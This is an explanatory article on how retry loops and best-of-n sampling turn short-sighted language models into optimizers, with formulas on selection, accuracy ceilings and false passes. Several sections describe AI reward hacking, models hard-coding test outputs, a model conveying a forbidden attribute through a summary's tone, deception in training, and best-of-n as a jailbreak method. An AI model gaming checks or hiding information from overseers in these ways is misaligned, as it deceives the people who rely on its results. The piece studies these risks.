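# Retry loops and best-of-n selection: how repeated sampling turns a short-sighted model into part of an optimizer

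## Myopic models and the loops built around them

Repeated sampling is the practice of running a generative model several times on the same request and keeping one of the results. It works because a language model writes by repeatedly computing probabilities for the next piece of text and drawing from them, so the same request can produce different outputs. A script that runs tests, a second model that scores outputs, or a person reading them then has to choose which one to keep. That outside program or person is the loop. An attempt is one complete output submitted for judgement, and the check (often called a "verifier" in papers) is whatever accepts, rejects or scores attempts.

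A long-standing hope in AI safety is that short-sighted models would be safe. A myopic model produces its outputs only for the current query or episode, not for their later effects. An episode is the stretch of interaction over which training scores an output. Such a model may be harmless on its own, but it is less clear that it stays harmless once a loop calls it a thousand times and keeps the output that scores best on some test.

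### Three senses of myopia

People use the word for three different properties, and a model can have one of them without the others.

One sense of "myopic" concerns how far ahead a model thinks. Language models are not myopic in this sense. A model predicting the next move in the record of a chess game does better if it works out the likely replies several moves deep. A model that could not represent the future at all would be bad at most tasks.

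Another is how far ahead outcomes have value. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, give the formal version. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and reward, training looks for the action $a_i$ in state $s_i$ that maximizes

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Myopic optimization keeps the first term and drops the sum, which is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$.

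How myopic a language model is depends a good deal on the unit of time. If the unit is a single word, language models are not quite myopic even in what they value, because the computation at each word feeds the computation at later words, and training tunes the early computation to help the later predictions. They come much closer to being myopic when the unit is a whole document or episode. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) uses the episode as its unit and describes a hypothetical violation in which a language model predicts badly on early documents so that its trainers feed it easier ones later.

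The remaining sense is consequence-blindness, in which the model's choice of output does not depend on any effect the output will have. Training on a fixed body of text comes close to this, because no prediction can change text that already exists. This argument weakens once the training text includes the model's own earlier outputs. A model that values only the current episode can still gain by misleading the person who scores that episode, whereas a consequence-blind model gains nothing from doing so.

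The hope that a myopic model will be safe depends on what the model values, and in its strictest versions on consequence-blindness. The model can still be capable of thinking ahead. It could work out a detailed ten-year plan because someone asked for one, yet place no value on whether anyone carries it out.

### The safety case

Resources, influence and not being switched off are useful to a system that aims at almost any distant outcome, but not to one that gives later outcomes no weight. Deception in training also depends on valuing later outcomes, because a model that behaves well now in order to act differently after release gives up something in the present for something later.

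*Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) illustrates myopia with a button that gives +1 reward in the current episode and −10 in the next. An agent that values only the current episode presses the button, while one that looks ahead does not. Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press it, because refraining has the same structure as deception, in which an agent accepts less reward now to get more later.

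Farquhar and colleagues prove a related result for their training method, which rewards each step immediately and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be. At any step, the agent has an incentive to control its present state and reward, but not later ones. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, which the experimenters graded partly on the model's own tests. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial. Its measured reward went up while its code did badly on unseen tests of the same specification. Under myopic training with the same step-by-step rewards, the measured reward was lower and the code was better. The result held over ten random seeds, but in a toy setting with only two steps per episode and a prompt that told the model to start out as a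 bad programmer.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the most developed recent version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They propose a Predictor whose training never uses the downstream effects of its answers as a signal, a condition they call consequence-invariance. They argue that dangerous Predictors are rare, because real harm would take coordinated errors across many answers, and that such training does not directly push toward them.

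The case has known gaps. An agent facing Xu and Hubinger's button might reason that its predecessor thinks exactly as it does, so if it presses, the predecessor probably pressed too and has already left it 10 worse off. Refraining then looks better by 9, even to an agent that values only its own episode. Xu and Hubinger also point out that any behaviour fits some short-sighted goal ("do not press the button" is one), so knowing that a model is myopic never settles whether it is safe. Training that rewards only the present also does not guarantee a myopic model.

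Two 2026 pieces from Redwood Research make similar points about reward-seekers, models that care about being rewarded and little else. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* rates these and similar models as notably safer in many ways than a model that schemes for control of the world, partly because separate instances generally don't share a goal. But *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* finds it worryingly likely that outsiders could sway reward-seekers by promising to reward them long after the fact.

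All these gaps concern the model itself. Veedrac's essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) assumes a model with nearly every property one could ask for, including no wants, no plans and no memory between calls, and locates the danger outside it. In the story, a user asks for a better way to get paperclips, and the model replies with a short script that queries the model for ideas, queries it again for code to implement each idea, and runs the code. If the user ran the script, the search for paperclips would continue outside the model, in the script and any further scripts it produced. The story is fiction with an extravagant ending, but its first step, a few lines of code that repeatedly call a model in pursuit of a goal, is now ordinary engineering.

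### One function and three tests

Suppose a programmer wants a function `is_leap(year)` that returns True for leap years and False for all others. The full rule is that a year is a leap year if 4 divides it, except for century years, which count only if 400 divides them. The programmer writes three unit tests, small automatic comparisons of the function's output with the right answer:

```
is_leap(2024) == True
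is_leap(2023) == False
is_leap(1900) == False
```

Here are five attempts a model might produce, with the number of tests each passes and the number of years each gets wrong in the calendar's 400-year cycle.

| Attempt | Tests passed | Years wrong, 2001–2400 |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Divisible by 4 and not by 100 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| `return year == 2024` | 3 of 3 | 96 |
| Divisible by 4 | 2 of 3 | 3 |
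| `return False` | 2 of 3 | 97 |

The check in this example is running the three tests. The goal is a function that is right for every year, and the number of tests passed is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. The second and third attempts in the table are false passes, which means they pass the check but do not do what the programmer wanted.

Specification gaming, which many papers call reward hacking, means satisfying the check without achieving the intended goal. The line `return year == 2024` is an example. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same trick in their coding experiment, where a model can hard-code the expected test outputs one by one. They concede that myopic training does nothing to stop this, because the trick takes only one step. The term does not imply intent here. Forgetting the 400-year exception is a mistake that a tired human would make, and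 the resulting code passes the check just as the hard-coded answer does.

Under Goodhart's law, a proxy becomes a worse guide to the goal when things are selected for scoring well on it. Before selection, the test count is some evidence of quality, since a draft that passes all three tests is more likely to be right than one that passes two. After a loop has rejected every draft that scores below three, all the survivors have the same score, so the count no longer distinguishes the full leap-year rule from a function that is wrong for 96 years in 400. The loop has also rejected "divisible by 4", which is wrong for only three years in 400.

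### Four loops

*OpenLoopEvolve* (2026) describes a recent approach called Loop Engineering, in which designers treat goals, verification, stopping rules and memory as parts of a loop outside the model. The loops below differ only in those parts.

Best-of-n draws a fixed number of attempts and keeps the one with the highest score.

```
best_of_n(prompt, n):
    attempts = n separate outputs of model(prompt)
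    return the attempt with the highest score
```

In best-of-n selection, every call gets the same prompt and receives nothing from the other calls. A scoring function rates each attempt, for instance by the number of tests it passes or by another model's rating. The loop stops after n attempts, even if none is good. Each attempt can be long. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents speed up the software that trains and runs AI models, compares one run of 12 or 24 hours with the best of two or four shorter runs that use the same total computing time. It reports that GPT-6 Astra did better with the single long run on all six tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 did better with several short runs on three of the six.

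Retry-until-pass needs no ranking, only a yes or a no.

```
retry_until_pass(prompt):
    repeat:
        attempt = model(prompt)
    until check(attempt) accepts
    return attempt
```

Again the prompt stays the same. The loop ends when an output first passes the check, so the number of draws depends on how often the model produces something acceptable. In practice the loop usually also has a limit on time or money.

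The next loop adds the reason for each failure to the prompt.

```
retry_with_error(prompt):
    context = prompt
    repeat:
        attempt = model(context)
        result = check(attempt)
        context = context + attempt + result.message
    until result accepts
    return attempt
```

After a first attempt of "divisible by 4", the message might read "is_leap(1900) returned True, expected False". The loop still checks each attempt and stops at the first one that passes, but the attempts are no longer independent, because the loop gives the model a record of what went wrong before each new one. The model doesn't need to remember earlier calls or optimize for later ones.

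In the last loop a person takes the place of the program.

```
regenerate(prompt, user):
    repeat:
        attempt = model(prompt)
        show attempt to user
    until user stops pressing "regenerate"
    return the attempt the user keeps
```

Each attempt usually starts from the same user request. The user judges the results by an unwritten standard that may shift between attempts, and stops when satisfied or tired. You can't tell which from a log of button presses. Someone who wants a leap-year function may run no tests and keep the version that looks most professional, which makes the code's appearance the proxy.

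### What the loop pursues and what the model pursues

A loop may be able to optimize an outcome that the model inside it does not pursue, as the leap-year function illustrates. A myopic model runs in a retry-until-pass loop, with a prompt that describes the function but leaves out the tests. If the programmer mistakenly writes the third test so that it requires True for 1900, the model, the prompt and the probabilities each call draws from stay the same. Yet the loop now rejects the full rule every time and returns something like "divisible by 4". The system's target has changed while the model has not, so the target must lie in the check.

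The loop can only return what the model sometimes produces, because it selects among finished attempts and does not steer the writing of any one of them. Within that limit, the system's horizon can be longer than the model's. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, distinguishes what a model does in one step from what a system around it can finish over many. It notes that the surrounding program can keep a long task going with a short-context model by summarizing as it goes.

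Farquhar and colleagues found a version of this problem in training. Instead of having the overseer judge each step, they had a frozen model finish the task and used the resulting score as the approval for the earlier step. The multi-step hacking came back, even though the trained model was still optimizing one step at a time. In a loan application task, the summary was supposed to leave out the applicant's nationality, but the model learned to convey it through the summary's tone, and the frozen model acted on it.

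Bengio and colleagues accept the general point. Their guarantees cover misalignment that arises within the Predictor, and they say outright that the guarantees don't prevent anyone from using it as part of an agentic system. They propose putting whatever agency a system needs into explicit code that people can audit, with the Predictor as a gate on what that code may do. Having the goal in a script rather than in billions of weights is a real advantage, but only if somebody reads the script and notices that three tests don't adequately represent a calendar.

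Today's agents are not purely myopic. Developers train them with reinforcement learning over long tasks, which *Environments as Scaffold* (2026) calls instrumental in improving the models behind such agents. This training rewards early steps for their later results, and *AI Safety* (2026) identifies that kind of reward as the difference between current frontier models and the Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) argues that training models to pursue long-term goals, whether through long episodes or through short ones designed to the same end, also makes them more likely to develop goals that extend beyond the episode.

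When one of today's coding agents submits `return year == 2024`, there are at least two possible explanations. The loop may have rejected genuine attempts until a hard-coded one passed, or training may have rewarded passing tests so heavily that the model writes the hard-coded line on its first try. Sampling many single attempts from the same model, without a loop or selection, would show how often it writes that line without having seen a failure. Few published accounts of agents that game their tests include this comparison.

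## How choosing among samples becomes optimization

Anyone who knows the check and how often a model writes each kind of output on a single request can calculate what a retry loop will return. Given that information, the model's goals, its training and whether it is myopic make no difference to the result.

### Retry-until-pass

Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability that one call to the model produces the output $y$, and $p$ for the probability that one output passes the check. The loop returns $y$ on attempt $k$ if the first $k-1$ attempts all fail and attempt $k$ produces $y$, which has probability $(1-p)^{k-1}\pi(y)$. Adding this up over every $k$ gives, for any output that passes,

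$$\pi(y)\left[1+(1-p)+(1-p)^2+\cdots\right]=\frac{\pi(y)}{p}$$

A retry loop that samples until an output passes draws from the model's own distribution conditioned on acceptance. Outputs that fail get probability zero, and every passing output becomes $1/p$ times as likely as before, where $p$ is the probability that a single attempt passes. If one passing output was twice as likely as another, it still is. The loop needs $1/p$ attempts on average. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the same results for a procedure they call rewind-and-repeat.

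The usual measure of how far the loop has moved the distribution is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Here it is the average, over accepted outputs, of the logarithm of the factor by which the loop has raised each output's probability. That factor is always $1/p$, so the divergence is $\ln(1/p)$ nats, or $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, and each halving of the pass rate $p$ adds one bit.

Someone with only a log of the attempts can still estimate this number. If a run took $M$ attempts, the sum $1 + 1/2 + \cdots + 1/(M-1)$ equals $\ln(1/p)$ on average, as Beirami and colleagues prove. A single run gives a noisy estimate, but a few hundred runs on the same task would give a good one.

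According to *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024), the model's distribution conditioned on passing the check is closer to the original than any other distribution that contains only passing outputs. In that sense, the retry loop makes the smallest change that satisfies the check. But if the check is flawed and the model writes hard-coded answers more readily than real solutions, even the smallest change may be a large shift toward hard-coded answers.

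### Best-of-n

For best-of-n, let $Q(y)$ be the share of the model's outputs that score below $y$. For $y$ to win, one of the $n$ draws has to be $y$ and the other $n-1$ have to score lower. If ties are rare enough to ignore, the probability of returning $y$ is

$$n\,Q(y)^{n-1}\,\pi(y)$$

which is the form used by Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*. The multiplier in front of $\pi(y)$ is close to zero for poor outputs and rises to $n$ for the very best.

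The KL divergence is again the average logarithm of the multiplier, $\ln n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\ln Q]$. The winner's $Q$ behaves like the largest of $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages $-1/n$. The shift is therefore

$$\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one scoring 0 and the other 1. Even if the loop returned the better output every time, the shift would be only $\ln 2$, while the formula grows without limit as the number of draws increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives conditions under which the formula is exact, mainly that each output has its own score and that scores vary continuously. Long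 texts come close to meeting these conditions, because a model rarely writes the same one twice, unless they are scored pass-or-fail, which leaves nearly all of them tied.

A retry loop with a pass rate of 1 in 1,024 looks similar to best-of-n with 1,024 draws if both use the same continuous score and the retry loop accepts any sample that scores in the top 1/1,024.

| | Retry-until-pass, p = 1/1,024 | Best-of-n, n = 1,024 |
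|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 1,024 on average | 1,024 exactly |
| Largest rise in any output's probability | 1,024-fold | up to 1,024-fold |
| Shift in nats | 6.93 | 5.93 |
| Shift in bits | 10 | about 8.6 |
| Chance of outscoring a fresh single output | 99.95% | 99.90% |

The missing 1.4 bits come from batches in which none of the 1,024 draws lands in the top 1/1,024. This happens about 37% of the time, and best-of-n then returns something that the retry loop would have rejected. Beirami and colleagues find that retrying raises the score more for the same amount of computing, while best-of-n gives a better chance of winning such a comparison for the same shift in the distribution.

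Best-of-n is nearly optimal on that second measure, though it takes only a few lines of code and no training. Gui and colleagues worked out the highest win rate, meaning how often a distribution beats the model's ordinary outputs on a score, that is possible at a given KL divergence from the model. Best-of-n falls short of that maximum by less than one percentage point at $n=2$, where the gap is widest.

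The use of bits here matches an older proposal in Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Measuring Optimization Power*, which suggests measuring an optimizer by how small a target it hits within the space of possible outcomes. Such measures need a baseline, the distribution of outcomes without any optimizing, which is often hard to choose. The review *Towards Measures of Optimisation* simply assumes that some default distribution exists. For a retry loop, the obvious baseline is the distribution of outputs from a single call. A loop that accepts one in 1,024 of those outputs does ten bits of optimizing, whether or not anything inside it has a goal.

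### When honest solutions are rare

On a programming task much harder than leap years, a single attempt might have a 0.001 probability of producing an honest solution that passes and a 0.0005 probability of producing specification gaming that passes. All other attempts fail. Someone reading single outputs would see gaming about once in 2,000 outputs. The pass rate is 0.0015, so the loop runs for about 667 attempts on average, and one third (0.0005/0.0015) of the solutions it accepts are gaming.

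The loop raises the shares of honest and gaming solutions by the same factor, 667, because it discards the failures that used to outnumber both. How bad the outcome is depends heavily on how often the model can do the task honestly. The table shows this with the gaming rate fixed at 0.0005.

| Honest passes per attempt | Average attempts | Gaming share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.5% |
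| 0.001 | 667 | 33% |
| 0.00001 | 1,961 | 98% |
| 0 | 2,000 | 100% |

In the bottom row no honest solution exists, perhaps because a test contradicts the specification, so every accepted output games the tests. An audit of single outputs would find the same gaming rate, 1 in 2,000, in all four rows. Retrying for longer doesn't help, because the share of false passes among accepted outputs limits accuracy.

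### The link to reinforcement learning

Developers commonly fine-tune language models by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The training looks for a new distribution $q$ that earns a high reward $r$ without drifting too far from the original model $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. The best possible $q$ has a simple form,

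$$q^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $q^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $q$, and the second is largest when $q$ equals $q^*$.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as an update on evidence in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The original model is the prior, the exponentiated reward is the evidence, and $q^*$ is the posterior. This interpretation depends on the penalty. Without it, the best policy would put all its probability on the highest-reward text, or on a few that tie for the highest reward.

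A retry loop can sample from exactly the same distribution, $q^*$, without changing the model's weights. If rewards are never above zero, $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ lies between 0 and 1, so the loop can accept each attempt $y$ with that probability and retry until one is accepted. Korbak and colleagues call filtering, their term for retry-until-pass, the simplest way to sample from such a posterior.

An ordinary pass-or-fail check is the extreme case because it never accepts a failing output. Suppose instead that training gives a reward of 0 for a pass and a penalty of $10\beta$ for a failure. On the hard task above, the best trained model would pass about 97% of the time on its first try, and a third of those passes would be gaming, the same share as in the retry loop. The developer would do the extra computation in a training run instead of making 667 calls per answer.

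*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses this equivalence in the other direction, to simulate reinforcement learning for black-box agents, which outsiders can query but not retrain. Its proof covers an agent's whole trajectory as well as a single text.

Best-of-n weights outputs by rank, so its distribution is not exactly the trained one. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) describes the two as close for large $n$ when rewards are bounded and some regularity conditions hold. Mroueh proves a version of this for finite $n$ but points out that most real reward models are unbounded by construction. But in an example with only three possible outputs, Beirami and colleagues found that the two methods could give very different distributions despite having almost the same win rates at a given KL divergence.

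The equivalence concerns the distribution that training aims at, which actual training only approximates. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that a strong penalty keeps the update modest, but that in practice explicit penalties often have little effect compared with stopping training early. Training also changes the model's answers to other prompts, and its effects last after the task is over, whereas a loop's effects end with the loop. These are good reasons to regard training as the more serious intervention, but optimization can happen without it. A developer who refuses to train a model on a set of tests, but retries until an output passes them, has still optimized the output against those tests.

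### What a loop cannot find

A loop can only find outputs the model already produces, and two bounds quantify this limit. Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that a single output belongs to some unwanted type, such as code that deletes the tests. Best-of-n can return an output of that type only if at least one of its $n$ draws belongs to it, which has probability at most $n\varepsilon$. Under retry-until-pass, the probability of returning one is at most $\varepsilon/p$, where $p$ is the probability that a single output passes, with equality when every output of that type passes.

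If one output in a billion is dangerous and one in ten passes, the retry loop returns a dangerous output at most once in a hundred million runs. Best-of-100 does so at most once in ten million. The sceptic is right about easy tasks with a moderate number of attempts. Quantilizers, proposed limited optimizers that pick at random from the top fraction of outputs, rely on the same kind of bound.

This reassurance no longer holds when $n$ approaches $1/\varepsilon$, or when $p$ falls toward $\varepsilon$ because little else passes. Suppose gaming has probability 0.0005, as before, and gaming outputs score higher than all others. Best-of-10 then returns a gaming output about 0.5% of the time, best-of-1,000 about 39%, and best-of-10,000 about 99%. In the last case the bound $n\varepsilon$ is 5, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

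The change can appear only at large $n$, with no sign of it at smaller $n$. In one of their simulations, Beirami and colleagues gave the three highest-scoring outputs probabilities of one in 100,000, one in 1,000 and one in ten. As $n$ grew, the shift in the distribution levelled off, then rose again around $n=1{,}000$ and again around $n=100{,}000$, as the rarer outputs began to appear among the samples. A developer who had tested this loop at $n=100$ could not have told from the results what it would return at $n=100{,}000$.

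It is also hard to estimate $\varepsilon$ by testing sampled outputs. If 3,000 single outputs contain no gaming, a tester can be about 95% confident that the gaming rate is below one in 1,000. For best-of-1,000, that gives a useless bound of 1. A bound of 1% would take roughly 300,000 clean outputs, and it would hold only for prompts like the ones tested. The estimate also has to cover every variant of the unwanted behaviour, because one particular way to cheat may be very rare even when cheating in general is not.

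Attackers already use repeated sampling to get outputs that a model rarely produces. Beirami and colleagues note that best-of-n with an adversarial reward is an effective way to jailbreak models, that is, to get outputs that their developers tried to prevent. This can work even if the model is no more likely to comply on later draws, as long as the attacker can score outputs for compliance and draws enough samples to get a compliant one.

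Both bounds assume that every attempt starts from the same prompt, so that $\varepsilon$ stays fixed. If a loop adds error messages to the prompt, an output that was rare on the first attempt may be common by the tenth.

### Is the loop an optimizer?

In the essay *Selection vs Control*, Abram Demski argues that people use "optimizer" for two things. A selection process generates candidates, gets feedback on each and outputs one. Only the final output matters, and trying one candidate doesn't change how good the others are. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has one path through the world, and every decision along it counts. Demski says the distinction is rough and has no formal definition.

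Best-of-n and retry-until-pass fit the description of selection almost perfectly, but they are its weakest form. Demski's most basic example of selection is a filter, which accepts some elements and rejects others. He considers its power limited because it allows only one iteration. Natural selection is far more powerful because each generation starts from the survivors of the last. Retry-until-pass is still a filter in Demski's terms, however long it runs, because attempt 500 comes from the same distribution as attempt 1. Its power therefore grows slowly with the number of attempts. A pass rate of one in a thousand corresponds to about ten bits of selection, and one in a million to about twenty.

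The fit depends on rejected attempts having no lasting effects. A program can delete a rejected essay, but if each attempt is a session in which a coding agent edits files and sends emails, rejecting the result doesn't recall the emails. Every attempt then matters, as it does in control, and the formulas above describe only the accepted output.

Demski also quotes a narrower definition from the literature on mesa-optimization, which studies trained models that are themselves optimizers. By this definition, an optimizer searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A myopic model may not do this, but the model and loop together do, because the loop carries out the search and the test file contains the objective. Whether "the AI" is an optimizer therefore depends on whether the speaker counts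 the loop as part of it.

Demski suggests that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. Both are useful for a loop. Analysing it as selection gives the number of bits of selection and the bounds on rare outputs. Analysing it as control means asking what the accepted output does once someone uses it, which matters because a loop can do very well on its own check and still produce outputs that work badly in practice.

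The essay *Accidental Optimizers* defines an accidental optimizer as something that optimizes a criterion without intending to. Its main example is a group of professors hoping for tenure, each with a more or less random strategy. Those who get tenure will have strategies that produce many citations, whether or not they tried to maximize citations. Similarly, a myopic model can be an accidental optimizer if its accepted code always passes the tests because the retry loop rejects code that fails.

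According to the essay, accidental optimizers should generalize poorly, so one way to spot them is to change the setting. This works on the accepted output, since the line `return year == 2024` fails as soon as a new test checks 2028. But the whole loop adapts to a changed test, as in the earlier case of the mistaken test for 1900. A commenter on the essay objected that accidental and deliberate optimizers differ only in the scope that the observer chooses. For loops that seems right, because testing the returned function, the model and the whole loop can give three different results.

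### Worries about optimizers that apply to loops

Specification gaming carries over in full, since it needs only a flawed check and a model that sometimes produces outputs that exploit the flaw. Unwanted side effects also carry over, but a side effect unrelated to passing the check will be as common among accepted outputs as it was before selection. Gui and colleagues found something similar in a dialogue task with $n=8$. Best-of-n won most comparisons with the original model but changed the average response length very little. They also warn that KL divergence can be a poor guide to which qualities of a text have changed.

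Selection makes a side effect more common when the side effect helps an output pass. Suppose one program in 1,000 switches off error reporting, one in 100 passes the check, and every program that switches off error reporting passes. Then a tenth of the accepted programs have error reporting switched off, although nobody asked for that and the check doesn't mention it.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the same problem with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump. The pump is non-sentient and contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. If it is set to heads, a coin comes up heads. The essay then imagines using it to get an elderly mother out of a burning building. If the pump checks only her distance from the building, it accepts any future in which she ends up far enough away, including futures in which she is dead. It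 treats these the same as equally probable futures in which she is safe, because it has no information about whether she is alive.

The loop doesn't plan across attempts. Because the prompt stays the same and the draws are independent, nothing in attempt 3 can make attempt 400 easier, and the script has no model of the future. Demski makes a related point that trained systems which steer toward an outcome without explicit planning might be severely misaligned, but not through a treacherous turn they had planned. An accepted output may still contain a plan, if the model wrote one and the check favoured it. That planning came from the model, and the bounds above limit how often the loop can elicit it.

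Intent to deceive doesn't carry over either, but people can still be deceived. If a person reads several answers and keeps the most convincing, a misleading answer may win because it leaves out doubts that an honest one would mention. The person is then misled more often than if they had read only one answer each time, even though no part of the system is trying to mislead them. But if separate attempts contain matching lies that hide something from the person checking them, independent sampling and a filter don't explain the coordination. An explanation would have to come from the model or some channel between the attempts.

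## Retrying until a pass-or-fail check accepts

If a check rejects a correct answer, a retry loop tries again and loses a little time. If the check accepts a wrong answer, the loop stops and returns it. So with no limit on attempts, the loop's accuracy is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, calculate that share from three numbers. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on a single attempt at the question, $T$ the fraction of its correct answers that the check accepts, and $F$ the fraction of its wrong answers that the check accepts. Then

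$$\text{accuracy of the loop}=\frac{aT}{aT+(1-a)F}$$

The denominator is the pass rate $p$ of a single attempt, so the loop takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The formula is easier to read in terms of odds:

$$\frac{\text{correct}}{\text{wrong}}\ \text{among accepted answers}=\frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{T}{F}$$

The check multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $T/F$ once, however many attempts the loop makes.

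### The accuracy ceiling

Take a check that accepts every correct answer and 5% of wrong ones, so that $T/F$ is 20.

| Accuracy of one attempt | Accepted answers that are correct | Average attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99.4% | 1.1 |
| 30% | 90% | 3 |
| 10% | 69% | 7 |
| 1% | 17% | 17 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20 |

The check is the same in every row. The same arithmetic applies to screening for a rare disease, where most positive results can be false even though the test is good. For 90% of accepted answers to be correct when single-attempt accuracy is 1%, the check could accept only about one in 900 wrong answers.

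False rejections also lower the maximum accuracy the loop can reach. If this check rejected half of the correct answers, the loop's accuracy would drop from 90% to 81% in the second row and from 17% to 9% in the fourth. Each time the check rejects a correct answer, the loop tries again and may accept a wrong one. If the check never accepts a wrong answer, as is roughly true of software that verifies formal proofs, false rejections only make the loop take longer.

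$F$ depends on the model as well as the check. The three leap-year tests reject every function that only tests for divisibility by 4, but accept every function whose only mistake is leaving out the 400-year rule. Two models with the same accuracy that tend to make different mistakes could therefore have very different values of $F$ on the same tests.

### Visible failures become hidden ones

In practice most loops have a limit. With the same check and a single-attempt accuracy of 1%, raising the limit has the following effect.

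| Maximum attempts | Correct answer | Wrong answer, accepted | No answer accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 50 | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| No limit | 17% | 83% | 0% |

The check rejects a single attempt 94% of the time. With unlimited retries, it eventually accepts an answer, but that answer is wrong 83% of the time. Someone who saw only the check's results would think the success rate had risen from 6% to 100%.

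The loop does find more correct answers, 17% instead of 1%. That may be a good trade if somebody examines every accepted answer afterwards. But a user who sees a failure knows to try something else or do the task by hand, and has no such warning when a wrong answer passes the check.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, simulated a very similar loop. The simulation used stored answers from Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, to 128 competition mathematics problems on which the model's average accuracy was 1.3%. The loop was allowed an average of 16 attempts per problem and moved on once the check accepted an answer. With a perfect check, it solved 14.6% of the problems and left the rest visibly unsolved. With a check that accepted 5% of wrong answers, it solved 12.7%, returned wrong answers to 79.4%, and left only about 8% visibly unsolved. Even when the check accepted only 1% of wrong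 answers, the loop returned slightly more wrong answers than correct ones. For 64% of the problems, the stored samples contained no correct answer, so any acceptance had to be false.

Those errors were simulated at random. Bae also used real reward models, models trained to score answers, and set each one's threshold to accept about 5% of wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B solves each of the questions less than 30% of the time. On mathematics problems with an average accuracy of 13%, the best reward model accepted 54% of correct answers. The formula predicts that 62% of accepted answers will be correct in this case. The simulated loop reached 64%, with an average of two attempts per problem.

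On hard science questions, another reward model accepted correct and wrong answers at about the same rate, so $T/F$ was close to 1 and retrying could not improve accuracy. About 11% of the accepted answers were correct, compared with 12% of single attempts.

### Making the check stricter

Some checks score each answer and accept it if the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold to reduce false passes lowers both $T$ and $F$, so it improves the loop's accuracy only if $F$ falls by a larger proportion. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots $T$ against $F$ over all possible thresholds. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for a given question, this curve and the model's accuracy completely determine how well the loop does.

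As the threshold rises, the loop needs more attempts and its accuracy approaches

$$\frac{s\,a}{s\,a+(1-a)}$$

where $s$ is the slope of the curve at its strictest end, where $F$ is close to zero. In other words, $s$ is the value of $T/F$ among the very highest-scoring answers. If it is 20, the limits are again 90% at a single-attempt accuracy of 30% and 17% at 1%. Accuracy reaches 100% only if the slope is infinite, for instance because some correct answers score higher than every wrong one.

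A developer can't predict this limit from early results. Accuracy at a low threshold depends on how well the check rejects the worst answers, but accuracy at a high threshold depends on how well it separates correct from wrong answers near the top. Dorner and colleagues prove that whatever the loop's accuracy has been up to some average number of attempts, its eventual accuracy could still be 0% or 100%. Accuracy can fall to zero if the highest-scoring answers are all wrong, as they would be if a few outputs exploited a flaw in the scoring. If higher scores always go with a better chance of being correct, accuracy can't decline, but it could still stop improving immediately or rise all the way to 100%.

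The experiments show a milder version of this. A small model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered school mathematics questions, and other language models scored its answers from 0 to 10. Over the whole test set, scorers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters gave the same accuracy with few attempts, but clearly different accuracy with more.

For these tests, Dorner and colleagues limited the retry loop to 25 attempts and counted running out of attempts as a wrong answer. That is a reasonable definition of accuracy, but it gives the same score to a loop that gives up and one that returns a wrong answer the check accepted.

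### Unit tests as the check

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured the ceiling for code in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024, presented at ICLR 2026). HumanEval is a set of short Python tasks, each with a limited number of unit tests, and HumanEval+ adds many more tests to the same tasks. They took at least 200 solutions per task from each model, used the HumanEval tests as the check, and ran the HumanEval+ tests on the solutions that passed to determine which were correct. They did the same with a second benchmark, MBPP, using 50 solutions per task.

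Weaker models had more false passes. Across several model families, the share of passing solutions that were correct rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt. Unless the tests change, that share is the highest accuracy a model can reach with unlimited retries, and for several models it was lower than the first-try accuracy of GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024.

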